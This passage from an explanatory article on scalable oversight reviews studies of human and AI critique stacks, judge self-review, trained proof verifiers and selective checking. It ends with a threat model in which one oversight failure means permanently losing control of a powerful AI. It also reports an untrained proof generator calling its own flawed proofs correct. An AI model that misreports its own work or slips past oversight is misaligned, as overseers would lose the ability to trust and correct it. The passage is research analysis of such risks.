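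In the second experiment, people judged two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on questions that were too hard for most of the participants. Each model wrote its own answers, critiques and second-order critiques. The questions came from the end of a Chinese school mathematics exam and from a test for university English majors. The table shows the participants' accuracy.

| Questions and model | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI second-order critiques |
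|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, 7B | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, 72B | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the AI's answers. Averaged over the four rows, accuracy was 62% when people judged answers, 64% when they judged critiques and 64% when they judged second-order critiques. In three of the rows, accuracy fell at the last level. People were more accurate than the AI output they judged, by an average of 5.3 points for both answers and critiques and 2.2 points for second-order critiques.

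Confidence followed a similar pattern. In mathematics it rose from 2.2 for people working alone to 3.2 and 3.6 when they judged the two models' critiques, then fell to 3.1 and 3.5 at the next level. People took about 22 minutes on the English questions without help and 15 to 18 minutes with it. In mathematics they took 21 to 25 minutes in all but one case.

Wen and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, since its outputs would all agree. That makes sense for a test of critiques, but a real stack of evaluators would also face the questions that the model always gets wrong.

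### When the critics are also AI

Wen and colleagues also had AI models critique themselves, without people. Across all questions, critiques at any level were usually no more accurate than the original answers. The results looked better on hard questions, which they defined as those a model sometimes answered correctly but less than 70% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen2.5 14B scored 26% on its answers, 40% on its critiques, 38% on second-order critiques and 39% on third-order critiques. In competition mathematics, the four scores were 32%, 35%, 35% and 36%.

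Another model, Gemma2 9B, scored 25%, 40%, 35% and 37% on TruthfulQA. So most of the benefit came from the first critique, and later levels added about a point or lowered accuracy. Part of the first gain may also be a selection effect. When questions are chosen because a model answered them badly, any new attempt will tend to score higher, since some of the bad answers were bad luck.

The breakdown by input helps explain why extra levels add so little. When a critic received two wrong answers, Gemma2 9B found the right one 14% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 1% of the time. At the third order, these rates were 3% and 1%. When one input was right and the other wrong, neither model did much better than a coin toss at any level. An upper level can correct a mistake if the level below disagrees about it, but these models rarely recovered when both inputs were wrong.

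Experiments from 2026 give mixed results on adding a level. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) had six models judge 534 items that a person had labelled, on questions such as whether an answer was harmful or contained personal information. Each model then reviewed its own verdict and explanation and corrected any errors it found. The experiment used three prompts with each model, and nearly all the combinations did worse after the review, with the largest drops in the two smallest models.

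GPT-4o was the best single judge, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The review lowered its average score by 0.01. A judge this accurate has little to gain from a second look and can still change a correct verdict to a wrong one. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results reflect an older generation than the publication date suggests. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey also published in 2026, similarly argues that extra layers have limited value because the models share biases and because the upper layer mostly checks whether a judgement is consistent instead of whether it is true.

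Training the critics seems to work better than asking a model to check itself. Shao and colleagues found that their untrained proof generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They made 24% of the generator's reward depend on how accurately it assessed its own proof. When the trained generator wrote 32 proofs of a problem and picked the one it judged best, that proof scored well above the average of the 32.

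For the hardest problems, the researchers added many checks at the same level instead of adding another level. A proof counted as finished once it passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians confirmed that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

DeepSeek's extra level, the meta-verifier, seems to have improved the verifier's reasons but not the accuracy of its scores. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that judges images. It reports that training worked substantially better when the verifier marked faults with boxes on the image than when it described them in words, provided that the training objectives were also decoupled. Boxes are probably easier for the upper level to check.

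*AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about sound recordings. It adds the model's critiques of its own answers to a reward that otherwise depends only on whether the answers are correct. This worked better than the correctness check alone, and better than combining that check with a judge that stayed the same throughout training. The model's critiques improve as it trains, whereas a fixed judge falls behind. The method needs 56 critiques for eight answers to a question, and the paper does not measure the added running time. It also leaves open whether the method would work for code or mathematics.

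These later results weaken the claim that AI models cannot usefully critique themselves, which was based on models not trained for the task. They are weaker evidence about the effect of adding more levels, because each experiment adds only one level of criticism. Newer models probably lose less accuracy when reviewing their own verdicts, since the larger models in Biskupski and Kleber's test lost less than the small ones. But shared mistakes may remain a problem for longer, because more capable models tend to make more similar errors.

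### How much work a stack can oversee

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of scalable oversight that correspond roughly to volume and depth. The 2016 definition concerns making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, and the 2022 definition concerns supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. According to the paper, there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated research would produce.

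Steps in nested oversight address only the second definition. A firm adds layers because it has more people to watch, but a chain needs four steps because its last model is much stronger than the first overseer, whether that model writes ten programs or ten million. A finite best number of steps therefore doesn't limit how much work the chain can oversee. A developer who solved the volume problem would still face the depth problem.

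Selective checking is one way to handle more volume. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) tests it on ideas for improving machine-learning systems, which can be checked reliably by running an experiment. An AI critic predicts 16 times whether an idea will work, and the system accepts the majority vote unless the votes are too divided, in which case it runs the experiment. Testing about 30% of the ideas this way caught about 70% of the critic's errors, whereas testing a random 30% would have caught about 30%. Using more than 16 votes brought little further gain. The remaining errors were those on which the critic was consistently wrong, so the votes were not divided enough to trigger an experiment.

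Selective checking reduces the number of experiments, but that number still grows in proportion to the number of ideas. A thousand ideas require about 300 experiments, and a million require about 300,000. If computers run the experiments, the developer can buy more computers. If people have to do the checking, they run out of time unless they check a smaller share as the volume grows.

People can do that if they only need to know the error rate, because the required sample size does not depend on the total number of drafts. Lijo's 352 faultless drafts would support an error rate below 0.85% whether there were a thousand drafts or a million. But at that rate, a million drafts could contain up to 8,500 errors. Whether this matters depends on how much harm each error does. In Calvo and Wellisz's firm, the owner loses part of one person's output when someone shirks, so losses grow in proportion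 to the firm's size and each new layer still adds profit.

The situation is different if a single failure is irreversible. Engels and colleagues consider a developer who has to oversee a powerful system repeatedly and permanently loses control the first time oversight fails. If each occasion has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of still being in control halves every ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*) occasions, which is about 69 occasions when *p* is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%.

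Volume then has a limit even with one level of oversight, and adding levels raises the limit only if it reduces *p*. Confirming a very low *p* by sampling is also slow. To be 95% confident that failures happen less than once in a million occasions, people would have to check about three million occasions and find no failures.
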